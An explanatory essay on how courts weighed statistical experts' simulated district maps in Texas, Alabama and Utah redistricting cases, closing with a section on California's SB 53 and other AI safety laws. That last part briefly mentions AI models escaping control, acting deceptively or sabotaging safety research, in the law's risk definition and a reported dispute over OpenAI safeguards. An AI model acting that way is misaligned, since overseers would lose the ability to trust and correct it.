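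Brown did not calculate how unlikely the coincidence was, and the probability depends on how many districts could have produced it. Suppose a group's share is equally likely to land anywhere between 40 and 60 percent, so that it has a 1 in 40 chance of landing between 50 and 50.5. The chance that three districts picked in advance would all land in that range is 1 in 64,000. But nobody picked these three in advance. If ten districts could have produced a result like this, the chance that at least three would is about 1 in 600. That is still strong evidence, but about a hundred times weaker than the first figure.

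An ensemble could have replaced these invented numbers with a count of the race-blind maps that had three such districts. The challengers had a suitable ensemble, but the charts Brown reproduced from it show each district's combined minority share, not the share of its largest group. The best statistics in the case therefore did not test the coincidence that mattered most to him.

Brown thought the challengers would probably win even if Kincaid had told the truth, because Kincaid was not a legislator and the legislature could have chosen his map for its racial makeup. An ensemble can help show how someone drew a map, but it can't settle why legislators voted for it.

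### Forty thousand Republican maps

The ensemble came from Moon Duchin. This time she took account of party and core retention and studied particular areas of the state, so Brown found that the Supreme Court's objections to her South Carolina report did not apply. Her program generated hundreds of thousands of maps without racial data, using 29 past elections to favor Republican wins. It also discouraged districts that crossed the boundaries of the state's new ones, which pulled her maps toward the real map and should have made it look less unusual. She then kept only the maps that met three conditions:

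- Republicans won at least as many districts as in the real map.
- Trump had beaten his 2024 opponent in at least as many districts.
- No more incumbents had to share a district.

About 40,000 maps remained. For each of three areas, Duchin ranked the districts in every map by minority share and compared the real map with the simulated ones at each rank. Her charts showed the middle half of the simulated maps as a box, with lines called whiskers reaching to the 1st and 99th percentiles.

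Around Houston, the real map had five districts outside the whiskers. Four had unusually few minority citizens, and one was more than 80 percent minority, compared with 60 to 70 percent in the simulations. In the Dallas area, one district was outside the whiskers and two were on the edge. In the area around Austin and San Antonio, every district fell within the whiskers, though three were well outside their boxes.

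Brown wrongly treated any district outside the whiskers as one that no simulated map had matched. At each rank, about 800 of the 40,000 maps also lie outside the whiskers. Duchin did testify that several of the real districts were beyond anything in her sample. The overall pattern is also hard to attribute to chance. The three areas have about 25 districts, so race-blind maps would average about half a district outside the whiskers, and the real map had six. This comparison is only rough because the districts are not independent, since packing minority voters into one leaves fewer for its neighbors.

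The state's lawyers objected that Duchin's maps were not Republican enough. She had anticipated this and run a check that tried to match the number of districts where Trump had more than 55 percent of the two-party vote, and the real map was still an outlier. The lawyers replied that Trump had nearly 60 percent in many of the disputed districts. Brown pointed out that others were close to 55, and that a minimum of 55 doesn't exclude districts at 60.

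The 55 percent check fits one of Kincaid's instructions well, because a ten-point win in a two-party race is 55 to 45. But it omits the rule that kept safe Republican incumbents above 60 percent. Making Republican districts safer usually means packing Democrats more tightly into the rest. In Houston, this would tend to create one district with a very high minority share and several with low shares, which is the pattern Duchin found. The omitted rule may therefore explain part of her result, but nobody measured how much.

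The lawyers also pointed out that Duchin had protected Democratic incumbents as well as Republican ones, which Kincaid had not done, and that ten of the people on her list of incumbents were no longer in Congress. She said she had been asking for updated addresses for months. No expert for the state submitted a report rebutting her, so Brown had only the lawyers' word that any of this would change the result, and he found her analysis highly credible.

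Most of the other evidence pointed the same way. The legislature kept 67.8 percent of District 37, a majority-white district that elected Democrats, but only 2.9 percent of District 9, a Democratic district with a nonwhite majority. It also raised the white share of District 27 from 44.1 to 52.8 percent, though the district was already Republican and the change gained the party no seat. Comparing districts that vote alike is a simple way to hold party constant, but two or three examples can't rule out local reasons. Brown accepted some claims but rejected those about District 33, which was still a coalition district, and District 22, where the white share had moved by less than two points.

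### Why not offer one of the forty thousand?

The challengers never submitted an alternative map. During the hearing, one of their lawyers spent hours trying to draw one on screen while cross-examining a state expert, who said, "I have a feeling I am their Alexander witness." Brown refused to count the result. He also refused to count Duchin's maps, because the challengers had put only charts of them into evidence.

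He gave three reasons for ruling in the challengers' favor anyway. They had direct evidence of motive, which *Alexander* treats differently. They were seeking a temporary order after a few weeks' preparation, not a final judgment after a year or more, and had probably run out of time. And Duchin's ensemble made him confident that they could produce a suitable map by the trial. In terms of the formula, he thought $s$ was low and $p$ was high.

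Lack of time is only a partial explanation. The legislature passed the map in late August and the hearing ended on October 10, but the lawsuit dated from 2021, and its experts already knew the state. Exporting one map from a file of 40,000 takes minutes, but making it good enough to survive cross-examination takes longer. If Duchin built her maps from whole precincts, someone would first have had to even out the district populations by hand. Kincaid also had instructions that she didn't model, such as keeping three particular counties whole in District 5. The state could have checked a single map against all of these instructions and rejected it for missing one.

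The third judge, Jerry Smith, argued in *Dissent from the Memorandum Opinion and Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* that Texas had obviously redrawn its map for partisan gain. The Fifth Circuit had written weeks earlier that this was the most obvious reason to redraw a map in the middle of a decade, and Republicans held the U.S. House by a very small margin. His argument is a strong explanation of why Texas redrew the map at all, but a weaker one of where the lines went, because under *Cooper* a legislature that sorts voters mainly by race breaks the law even if its final goal is partisan.

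When the U.S. Supreme Court suspended Brown's ruling on December 4, the majority faulted him for not treating the lack of an alternative map as "dispositive or near-dispositive." This went further than *Alexander*, which had reserved that effect mainly for cases without direct evidence. The majority evidently considered the Texas evidence ambiguous, since it also faulted Brown for reading ambiguous evidence against the legislature. Alito, joined by two other justices, wrote that the experts could easily have made an alternative map if one were possible, so its absence strongly suggested that the legislature's map was partisan.

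Kagan's dissent accused the majority of overriding months of work after a "perusal, over a holiday weekend, of a cold paper record." She relied on Duchin's ensemble, noting that none of its tens of thousands of maps had racial demographics like those of the real one. The majority did not mention Duchin's maps. In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed Brown's ruling in a single sentence that referred to the December order. There had not yet been a trial at which the challengers might have offered a map.

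An alternative map shows that the state could have met its aims with different lines. It doesn't show that a race-blind mapmaker would probably have drawn different ones, because the challengers may have searched through thousands of maps to find it. An ensemble measures how likely that is, so it is better evidence of intent if its rules match the state's aims. But a judge can check a single map against each of the state's aims, while with an ensemble the judge has to trust the expert's code and filters, so challengers are safest offering both.

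### Callais: the state's criteria become the baseline

Two days after it reversed the Texas ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court brought the alternative map into vote-dilution cases in *Callais*. Section 2 protects minority voters from having "less opportunity than other members of the electorate" to elect the candidates they prefer. Judges need a baseline to decide what counts as less, and Alito, writing for six justices, took that baseline from the state's own criteria.

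He reasoned that a voter's chance of electing a candidate depends on who else lives in the district, which depends on how the state draws its lines. He described the process as a computer program whose settings include the number of districts, the allowed difference in population, and any lawful priorities the legislature adds, such as keeping counties whole, protecting incumbents or helping one party. The opportunity these settings produce is the baseline, and a minority voter is entitled to "nothing less and nothing more."

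This is close to the "race-neutral benchmark" that the Court had rejected in *Milligan* three years earlier. Alito answered that *Milligan* had depended on one complicated test that Alabama called essential, and that Alabama had not claimed a partisan aim. Kagan replied that the new rules follow the same logic. She was right that both approaches compare the real map with what lawful aims alone would produce. They differ mainly in practice, because under *Callais* challengers must produce a single race-blind map that meets all the state's aims "just as well" as the real one, rather than the average of an ensemble.

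The Louisiana case shows how strict this is. The challengers' map put each of the six incumbents in a separate district, and the trial judge accepted that this protected them. But one Republican incumbent, Julia Letlow, would have faced more than twice as many registered Democrats as Republicans. Alito wrote that an incumbent who will lose re-election is not protected, so the map failed.

The challengers' analysis of voting patterns must now also control for party. In *Gingles*, the evidence came from a time and place where nearly everyone voted Democratic, and most white voters refused to support Black candidates in the party's primaries. Evidence of that kind still counts, but a split in which Black voters choose Democrats and white voters choose Republicans no longer helps to prove a claim. Kagan objected that in most places racially divided voting takes the form of party voting, so controlling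 for party removes what the test was meant to measure.

According to Alito, a strong inference of racial motive arises when a state's program yields numerous maps with majority-minority districts, but the state enacts a map with none and can't give a legitimate reason for rejecting all the others. Judges can draw this inference without working out what individual legislators were thinking.

An ensemble is the natural way to prove this. An expert would program the state's criteria, leave out race, and count the simulated maps with majority-minority districts. Alito did not define "numerous," and the count depends on which criteria the expert includes. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 simulated maps have a majority-Black district. If the state adds a target for Republican seats, perhaps 50 of the 4,000 meet it, and perhaps none do if the state also wants each incumbent to win by ten points. In Kagan's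 circle state, the count falls to zero once the legislature asks for six Republican seats.

The example is therefore most persuasive where minority voters are not all in one party, or where the state's partisan aims still allow a majority-minority district. Texas may be closer to this situation than Louisiana. Abbott said that the new majority-Hispanic districts would elect Hispanic Republicans, which would be impossible if all Hispanic voters were Democrats.

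Kagan thought the state could nearly always find a nonracial reason for its lines. If party didn't explain them, the state could say it was protecting an incumbent whom one racial group happened to favor, or keeping an old district's core. She argued that Congress had already rejected a test of motive. After the Court required proof of intent in *Mobile v. Bolden* (1980), private challengers filed 10 vote-dilution suits the next year, down from 60 the year before. Congress rewrote Section 2 in 1982 so that a map's results could be enough to prove a violation. Alito replied that challengers need only raise a strong inference of intent, not prove it. Kagan wrote that she would welcome this if lower courts took it seriously, but doubted they would.

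### Alabama, June 2026

The first test came in Alabama within weeks. After losing *Milligan* in 2023, the legislature had passed another map with one majority-Black district. A three-judge court heard 51 witnesses over 11 days and found that the state had discriminated intentionally. The judges found that the legislature's new criteria for the map made a second district where Black voters could elect their candidate "mathematically impossible." The Supreme Court set that ruling aside after *Callais*. The same judges reconsidered the evidence and blocked the map again on May 26.

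In *Allen v. Milligan* (2026), an unsigned order of June 2, a Supreme Court majority suspended the new ruling while the state appealed. It held that the lower-court judges had wrongly treated the state's legal disagreement with them as proof of racial hostility. It also held that the challengers' map did not do as well as the state's at keeping the Gulf Coast together and incumbents in separate districts. The majority applied this comparison of maps to both the constitutional claim of intentional discrimination and the Section 2 claim.

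Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued that *Callais* had not changed the law on intentional discrimination, which requires only that race be one motivating factor. The trial judges had also given the legislature unusual benefit of the doubt, setting aside Alabama's history of discrimination and giving no weight to what minority legislators had said about the map.

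There was almost no evidence for the usual partisan explanation. Alabama's written criteria did not mention party, and neither of the legislators who led the process testified that they drew the map for partisan reasons. The only evidence about incumbents showed that the state wanted to protect all of them, including its one Democrat. The challengers' map failed because of ordinary criteria, which the legislature had adopted after a court ordered it to draw a second district where Black voters could elect their candidate.

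Under the *Callais* baseline, an expert simulates maps using the state's criteria as given. If the legislature chose a criterion because it would rule out a second such district, a simulation that follows that criterion will make the result look neutral. The trial judges found the problem by looking at when the criteria appeared and how they differed from the state's earlier guidelines. An expert could have supported their finding by simulating one set of maps under the old guidelines and another under the new, to measure how much the change mattered.

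## How do judges choose between competing experts and competing tests?

Two experts can simulate district maps for the same state and get opposite results, and a judge with no statistical training must then decide which expert to believe. The judge can exclude a weak analysis, or admit it and give it little weight. Judges in redistricting cases usually admit it, so the experts mostly argue over how much weight each analysis deserves.

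### Excluding evidence or weighing it

In federal courts the modern test comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. The U.S. Supreme Court told trial judges to check that an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears the conclusions. It suggested several questions:

- Can anyone test the method, and has anyone done so?
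- Have other specialists reviewed and published it?
- How often does it go wrong?
- Do any standards control how people use it?
- Does the field generally accept it?

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, expert testimony must help the court and rest on enough data, and the expert must have used a reliable method and applied it reliably to the case. A December 2023 amendment made explicit that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. The drafting committee thought too many judges had left doubts about an expert's data to the jury.

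Ensembles meet some of the *Daubert* criteria better than others. Specialists have published the main samplers and tested them on maps small enough that every possible plan can be listed. But the error rate is unclear, since Clark and colleagues found that one ensemble test missed between 2 percent and more than 99 percent of rigged maps, depending on the measure of partisan advantage. There is also no agreed standard for the county rule, the population tolerance or the compactness setting.

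Judges still rarely exclude this evidence, because redistricting cases have no jury. Challengers ask for an order blocking a map, which a judge decides, and the rule for excluding expert evidence exists mainly to stop unreliable experts from misleading jurors. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted in *United States v. Brown* (2005) that excluding an analysis does little to protect a judge who has to study it first. Hearing everything also leaves a full record if an appeals court disagrees.

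Rule 702 has no exception for trials without a jury, but judges in those trials often admit disputed expert testimony and weigh it later. This can leave their reasoning less clear, because a judge who excludes an expert has to say which requirement the expert failed to meet, while a judge who weighs the testimony may say only that one witness was more credible than another.

State courts have their own versions of the rule, and Utah's also requires a threshold showing that an expert's methods are reliable. In the 2025 Utah case, the judge heard all six experts and then explained how much weight each deserved.

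### A legislature writes the test for its own map

Judge Dianna Gibson's *Ruling and Order* (2025) describes how the dispute began. In 2018 Utah's voters approved Proposition 4, which requires mapmakers to prioritize equal population, keeping towns whole, keeping counties whole and drawing compact districts, in that order. It bans any map that "purposefully or unduly" favors a party and requires the "best available" data and statistical methods for checking this. The legislature repealed the measure in 2020. Its 2021 map cut Salt Lake County, where the state's Democrats are concentrated, into four pieces. In August 2025 Gibson ruled that the repeal had violated the voters' constitutional right to reform their government, and she blocked the map.

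On October 6 the legislature passed a replacement, known as Map C. The same day it passed S.B. 1011, a law that fixed the statistical tests for congressional maps:

- **Partisan bias.** If the statewide vote were tied, each party would have to win exactly half the seats.
- **Mean–median difference.** The gap between a party's average and median district could not exceed 2 points.
- **Ranked marginal deviation.** The map could not differ from a typical simulated map by more than 95 percent of the simulated maps did. The ensemble needed at least 4,000 maps.

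For part of the analysis, the law also required experts to discard every simulated map that failed the partisan bias test. Judges could consider only the results of these tests when deciding whether a map favored a party.

For example, two maps of a state like Utah might each have four districts with equal turnout and an average Republican vote share of 65 percent. To imitate a tied election, the partisan bias test subtracts 15 points from the Republican share in every district.

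| | Map P | Map Q |
|---|---|---|
| Republican share by district | 40, 72, 73, 75 | 62, 63, 67, 68 |
| Seats Democrats really win | 1 | 0 |
| Republican share after the shift | 25, 57, 58, 60 | 47, 48, 52, 53 |
| Republican seats in the imaginary tie | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Partisan bias test | Fails | Passes |
| Mean–median difference | 7.5 points | 0 |

Map P fails because it supposedly favors Republicans, although it is the only map that gives Democrats a seat. Map Q passes even though Democrats win no seats under it.

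This is because a district votes Democratic in the imaginary tie only if it is less Republican than the state. A map with four districts therefore passes when exactly two of them are. Map P fails because it concentrates Democrats in the first district, which they win, and leaves the other three more Republican than the state. Map Q passes because it spreads those Democrats over two districts that are slightly less Republican than the state, but they lose both. A map can pass and still have a Democratic seat, but Democrats usually have to win that seat by a smaller margin. Map 2, one of the two maps that the challengers proposed, passed with a district that was about 47 percent Republican.

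The mean–median test agrees with the partisan bias test about both maps, but the efficiency gap does not. By Ellenberg's formula, the gap is 5 percent in favor of Democrats for Map P and 20 percent in favor of Republicans for Map Q.

Specialists call this the "Utah paradox," and all five experts who testified about the tests acknowledged it. Gary King, who developed the partisan bias test with Andrew Gelman, has warned against using it where one party always wins. Jonathan Katz of Caltech, the legislature's own expert on that test, had written that a promise of symmetry "seems empty" to a minority party that will never win half the vote. In a report for an earlier New York case, Katz had declined to use the mean–median test because one party dominated the state.

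The legislature did not apply the partisan bias test to its own House and Senate maps, which would have failed. Yet Sean Trende, the expert who drew Map C, had told legislators that the test was much more useful for chambers with many districts.

In reply, the Utah State Legislature's *Legislative Defendants' Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* pointed out that Gibson's August ruling had left legislators discretion to decide which methods were the "best available." It called S.B. 1011 a good-faith effort to define vague terms. Gibson answered that legislators could use this discretion to carry out Proposition 4 but not to defeat it, and she blocked the law.

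She had good evidence for this. The challengers' expert Jowei Chen, whose simulations had been used in cases in Pennsylvania and North Carolina, drew 10,000 maps under Proposition 4's criteria without political data. Only 11 passed the partisan bias test, and six of those gave Republicans all four seats. The test rejected 9,988 of the 9,993 maps that had a Democratic seat, but only one of the seven that had none.

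### Four ensembles, four answers

With S.B. 1011 blocked, Gibson had to decide whether Map C favored Republicans more than Utah's geography and redistricting criteria could explain. The experts discussed several ensembles, and an ordinary Utah map looked very different from one ensemble to another.

| Ensemble | Maps | How it treated the criteria | Share with four Republican seats |
|---|---|---|---|
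| Chen | 10,000 | Proposition 4's criteria in order, with equal populations and three county splits in every map | 0.07% |
| ALARM, a project by researchers affiliated with Harvard | 6,000 | The criteria of the 2020 law, including keeping old districts together | About 55% |
| Trende's "Base" set | 100,000 | Whole precincts, with the borders of several counties ignored | About 40% |
| Michael Barber, Brigham Young University | 50,000 | Few splits of any county except Salt Lake | About half |

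A map with four Republican seats is very unusual in the first row and normal in the second. The voters are the same, so most of the difference must come from the experts' rules. Gibson accepted only Chen's ensemble as a fair comparison, and she gave a separate reason for rejecting each of the others.

The ALARM maps were competent, and the researchers had not made them for any party in the case. But the maps followed the criteria of the law that replaced Proposition 4, and Gibson had since struck that law down. Those criteria included keeping old districts together, which matters a great deal because the old map had split Salt Lake County into four.

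Trende's report wrongly said that his maps split each county at most once and that every district was in one piece. He had set the program to ignore the borders of Salt Lake, Utah and several other counties, and nearly half the maps in his "Base" set had a district in disconnected pieces. His maps most often had eight county splits, though Chen had shown that three were enough.

Barber had exempted only Salt Lake County from his rule for minimizing county splits. The county has too many people for one district, so every map must split it, but two pieces are enough. Nearly 64 percent of his maps cut it into four pieces, and fewer than 2 percent cut it into two. He called the exemption intentional, but in his first report he had said only that the program minimized county splits. On cross-examination he agreed that he knew Utah's Democrats were concentrated in Salt Lake County.

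Chen showed that these errors mattered because they changed the partisan makeup of the districts. When a program ignores county lines, it mixes Salt Lake County's Democrats with the Republicans around them, so each district's partisan makeup is closer to the state's. In Trende's own maps, the share of maps with a Democratic-leaning district fell as county splits rose. Disconnected districts had a similar effect. Republicans held all four seats in 34.5 percent of the "Base" maps with no disconnected districts and in 75 percent of those where all four were disconnected.

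Chen then kept only the maps from Trende's sets that followed the law more closely. Among those with four or fewer county splits, Map C's least Republican district was outside the normal range. Map C also failed S.B. 1011's ranked marginal deviation test when he kept only maps with six or fewer splits, or only the more compact maps. This is the strongest evidence in the case because it doesn't depend on trusting Chen's program. Map C stood out even with a looser limit than the three county splits Chen had allowed, which a critic could call too strict a reading of the county rule.

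Some of Gibson's other reasons were weaker. She criticized Barber because 41,629 of his 50,000 maps duplicated at least one other and one map appeared 113 times in a row, while Chen's sample had no duplicates. Barber replied that a good map should appear more often. He was right in principle, because a sampler that gives some maps more weight should repeat those maps. In the nine-cell state, a perfect sample of 10,000 maps would repeat each of the ten possible maps about a thousand times. But a real state has far more possible maps, and Barber's sample contained only 14,668 distinct ones, so it held much less information than its size suggested. The absence of duplicates in Chen's sample does not prove that it was representative.

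Gibson also preferred Chen's maps because every district had the same population. Trende's program could only move whole precincts, so his districts differed slightly in population. DeFord and colleagues had argued that such small differences rarely matter, and it is unclear how much they mattered in Utah.

### Whom Gibson believed

Gibson gave Chen's work "great weight" and credited Christopher Warshaw, another expert for the challengers. Warshaw calculated that Map C had an efficiency gap of 11.7 percent in favor of Republicans. That was more lopsided than 80 percent of the congressional maps used over the previous 50 years in states with at least four districts.

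Judge Gibson called Katz one of the foremost authorities on the partisan bias test but gave his testimony little weight. He had not read Proposition 4, his report never mentioned Utah, and he offered no opinion on any of the maps. His most useful testimony, that he would never judge a map by one or two strict cutoffs, helped the challengers. Barber's report similarly recommended reading several measures together against a neutral ensemble. Gibson quoted both men in support of her case against the law their own side was defending.

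Trende drew Map C by hand, simulated the maps that reassured legislators it was fair, and defended both in court. He said he had not considered political data while drawing, but then admitted that the software had displayed each precinct's partisan score throughout. A leader of the legislature's redistricting committee had objected when members of the public used the same software with that data visible. Trende had also looked at political data while adjusting the geographic limits in one of his ensembles, which makes it hard to call that ensemble neutral. Gibson found him forthcoming about his errors but gave his analysis little weight because he had made so many.

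Her view of Barber is less clear. She called his testimony "helpful and mostly credible" in one part of the order but gave it little weight in another.

The order contains less independent judgment than it might seem to. Each side sends the judge a draft of the findings it wants, and Gibson's wording often matches the League of Women Voters of Utah's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, including its description of Chen as "credible, careful, and lucid." Gibson did add that Chen had given his algorithms to the other experts, and she removed a claim that Katz had been defensive under questioning. In federal courts, appeal judges must defer even to findings that a trial judge copied from one side, although the U.S. Supreme Court criticized such copying in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985).

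On November 10, 2025, Gibson found that Map C was more Republican than over 99 percent of the maps that neutral mapmaking would produce. In Chen's ensemble, the least Republican district was usually between 42.6 and 45.5 percent Republican. In Map C it was 56.1 percent, higher than in 99.97 percent of the simulations. She also wrote that the odds that neutral criteria alone had produced Map C's skew were below 1 in 1,000. That treats a p-value as the probability that the map was drawn neutrally, the same mistake the North Carolina judges made in *Lewis*. The error probably didn't change the result, since she also had the history of the map, and Map C split more towns than necessary and divided Utah County one extra time.

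She replaced it with the challengers' Map 1, which the redistricting expert Kassra Oskooii had made by slightly adjusting one of Chen's simulated maps. Map 2 also met Proposition 4's criteria, but Oskooii had built it from Map C, and it scored worse on several measures.

### No review of the experts so far

No appeal court has yet reviewed these findings. In February 2026 the Utah Supreme Court dismissed the legislature's appeal against the August 2025 ruling, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *Utah Supreme Court Order Dismissing Legislature's Appeal* (2026). The League of Women Voters of Utah's *LWV Intervenors' Notice of Utah Supreme Court Decision* (2026) reports that the court did so because it lacked jurisdiction under a procedural rule that limits appeals before a case is over.

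Republican officials, including two members of Congress, also sued in federal court. They argued that the U.S. Constitution gives judges no power to set congressional district lines (Giroux, 2026, *Utah Supreme Court Rejects GOP Bid to Halt New Congressional Map*). The federal court left Map 1 in place for the 2026 election, and the plaintiffs later dropped the suit, according to KSL.

The latest dispute is about who should hear the case. A new Utah law allows some constitutional cases to move to a three-judge panel, and the challengers want to block it. The Utah Supreme Court heard arguments in October 2026 but had not ruled by December 4, according to KSL's *Utah Supreme Court justice who signed Proposition 4 repeal petition will stay*. A campaign to repeal Proposition 4 by popular vote failed.

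### The tied election arrives

Gibson's main objection to the partisan bias test was that it relies on a hypothetical tied statewide election, which she wrote "simply does not occur in Utah." Republicans had won every statewide race in the law's index for 25 years, usually by more than 20 points, but a year after she wrote this, Utah came close to a tie.

In November 2026, Democrats won one of Utah's four seats under Map 1. Schott (2026), in *Utah Republicans' least favorite judge may have saved them a House seat*, re-tallied the precinct votes for Congress under other maps. The table shows Democratic leads in percentage points with a plus sign and Republican leads with a minus sign. The last column is the simple average of the four districts.

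| Map | Democrats' best district | Second | Third | Worst | Democratic seats | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1, adopted by Gibson | +44.7 | −7.1 | −13.9 | −20.8 | 1 | +0.7 |
| Map C | +17.3 | +16.6 | −7.2 | −26.6 | 2 | Even |
| 2021 map | +3.0 | +2.8 | −1.0 | −2.6 | 2 | +0.6 |

Roth (2026), in *How Utah's redistricting fight may have backfired on Democrats*, reached a similar conclusion. With about half the vote, Democrats won one seat under Map 1 and would have won two under Map C, as the partisan bias test predicts.

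Gibson had also doubted that a swing to a tie would be the same in every district, but a uniform swing predicted the new results quite well. In Chen's index of past elections, Republicans had about 65.8 percent statewide and 43 percent in District 1 of Map 1. Subtracting the 15.8 points needed for a statewide tie from their District 1 share gives a Democratic margin of about 46 points, and the actual margin was 44.7. The same calculation for District 3 of Map C gives about 19 points, and Schott's figure is 16.6.

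This is a single election in a very good year for Democrats. Ben McAdams, who won District 1, is a former congressman, and voters might have chosen differently with other candidates on the ballot. The results are also weak evidence of what legislators intended in 2025. Democrats would have won no seats under Map C in any of the past elections that Barber had examined. A mapmaker who spreads the other party's voters thinly across several districts usually wins them all, but risks losing several at once in a bad year.

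The result weakens the case for ignoring the test. Knowing how a map behaves in a tie is more useful the more likely a tie is. Under S.B. 1011, the test could disqualify almost any map, while Gibson gave it "little to no weight." Barber's advice to read several measures together looks better than either approach.

### The same experts on other sides

Trende and Barber were on opposite sides of *Harkenrider v. Hochul*, a 2022 New York case. The state's constitution bans maps drawn to favor a party, and Democrats in the legislature had passed a congressional map that seemed likely to give them 22 of 26 seats. Trende simulated alternative maps for the Republican voters who sued, and Barber testified for the Democrats who defended the legislature's map. The trial judge found beyond a reasonable doubt that it was a partisan gerrymander. New York's highest court upheld that finding that April and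 also held that the legislature had broken the required procedure. Dissenting judges objected that Trende's program had left out communities of interest, which the constitution requires mapmakers to consider.

Trende's simulations helped defeat a Democratic map in New York, but Gibson rejected the simulations he offered in defense of a Republican map in Utah. He used much the same method both times. The main difference is that his opponents in Utah showed that he had broken the rules he claimed to follow, and that this had shifted the result.

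In Pennsylvania, also in 2022, Barber simulated state House maps for the chamber's Republican leader and concluded that the commission's new map strongly favored Democrats. Kosuke Imai disputed this on behalf of the commission, and the state supreme court upheld the map. O'Sullivan, Imai and McCartan later ran simulations for the same state, and their results suggest that the answer depends on the measure. An expert could call the map nearly ordinary based on its number of Democratic seats, or extreme based on its number of competitive districts.

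### What helped experts win, and where it failed

Chen's clearest advantage in Utah was that he took his criteria from the law and ranked them as the law does. A judge can check this without understanding the algorithm. But the approach fails if the mapmaker had a lawful aim that isn't in the published criteria, which is how Imai's simulations for South Carolina failed in the U.S. Supreme Court. The law can also change. The ALARM researchers followed Utah's criteria as they stood in 2021, and Gibson struck those criteria down four years later.

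Sharing the code helped Chen too. The legislature's lawyers attacked him for using a proprietary program, whereas Trende and Barber used redist, a free package whose code anyone can read. Chen won because he gave his program to the opposing experts, who identified no errors in it, while Trende and Barber had described their own settings incorrectly. For a judge, an accurate account of the settings matters more than a public code library. But sharing code helps only if the other side uses it. In *Alexander*, Trende never reran Jordan Ragusa's code, and Trende's side still won.

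Chen and Warshaw also repeated their calculations with different sets of past elections, and Map C stood out each time. Gibson counted this in their favor. But robustness checks test only the assumptions that an expert thinks to vary, and Republicans had won all of these elections comfortably, so the checks could not show what would happen in a tie.

Several measures showed that Map C was extreme, but they were not all independent. The least Republican district, the spread between districts and the ranked marginal deviation were all compared with Chen's ensemble, so a mistake in the ensemble would have distorted all three. Warshaw's efficiency gap was a separate check because he compared it with real maps from other states. Agreement can also be misleading under S.B. 1011, whose partisan bias and mean–median tests gave matching results on Map P and Map Q because both tests favor maps with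 middle districts near the state average.

Chen also answered his opponents with their own maps, which persuaded Gibson more than a general criticism would have. Moon Duchin's analysis went unrebutted in Texas, but her side still lost in the U.S. Supreme Court, which required judges to read ambiguous evidence in the legislature's favor. In Utah, Proposition 4 required Gibson to examine the map afresh, and the challengers needed only to show that their case was more likely true than not. S.B. 1011 would have required clear and convincing evidence that legislators had meant to favor a party, and Gibson wrote that the evidence against Map C met that standard too.

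## What safety evidence do AI companies now owe to regulators and courts?

Judge Gibson could reject both Utah's map and the legislature's own tests for it because voters had already adopted a standard that bound the legislature. AI companies rarely face such an outside standard. California and New York require the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. The European Union also lets companies write much of their own plan, but its regulator can examine the plan and test the model. US consumer-protection agencies mainly compare what a company told the public with what it did.

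| Law | What the company must produce | Who judges it | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A published safety plan, risk summaries, incident reports | The attorney general, then a state court | The state must prove a violation |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | A published safety plan, disclosures, incident reports | The Department of Financial Services | The state must prove a violation |
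| AI Act (European Union) | Model evaluations, risk assessments, incident reports | The European Commission | The company must show that it complies, but the Commission must establish fault before fining it |
| Federal Trade Commission Act (United States) | Whatever documents the agency demands | The agency, then usually a federal court | The agency must prove that the company misled or harmed consumers |

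### California: write a plan, then follow it

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers frontier models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines these as general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a *frontier AI framework*, which describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services nonpublic summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

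The law lists the subjects that a framework must cover but leaves the content to the company. For example, a framework must describe the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but no state body sets or approves them. It must also describe how the company uses outside evaluators, and each model's report must state how much they were involved. The law requires no minimum involvement, so a company could apparently report that there was none.

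A company breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, whereas voters usually bring redistricting cases. Lawmakers added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. For the smallest company with these duties, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

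Companies can also change their frameworks, but they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days of a material change. A company that finds a commitment inconvenient can drop it before releasing a model, and it breaks this part of the law only if it leaves the commitment in its framework but ignores it. This rewards vague promises, because the state can easily check whether a company ran a test named in its framework but would struggle to prove that it failed to take "appropriate" care.

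### What the numbers in SB 53 measure

The numbers in SB 53 define who the law covers and how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic. A *catastrophic risk* is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or by escaping control.

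The law sets no minimum probability for such an incident. A one-in-ten chance of killing 60 people is surely material, and a one-in-a-billion chance probably isn't, but a company has to choose its own threshold between them. Under the single-incident rule, ten separate incidents that each killed 40 people would not count, however predictable they were.

The definition does settle what a model should be compared against when measuring its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond what people could already do. It excludes information that anyone could get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. A company can therefore discount an answer that is also in a textbook, but not one available elsewhere only from a rival's model. If rival models counted, each new model could look harmless compared with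 the last, even as all of them became more dangerous. The legislature has in effect fixed the comparison set, which redistricting experts usually had to argue about in court.

### The first dispute over a published plan

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI had rated its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as a high cybersecurity risk. Its framework required special safeguards to stop such models from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

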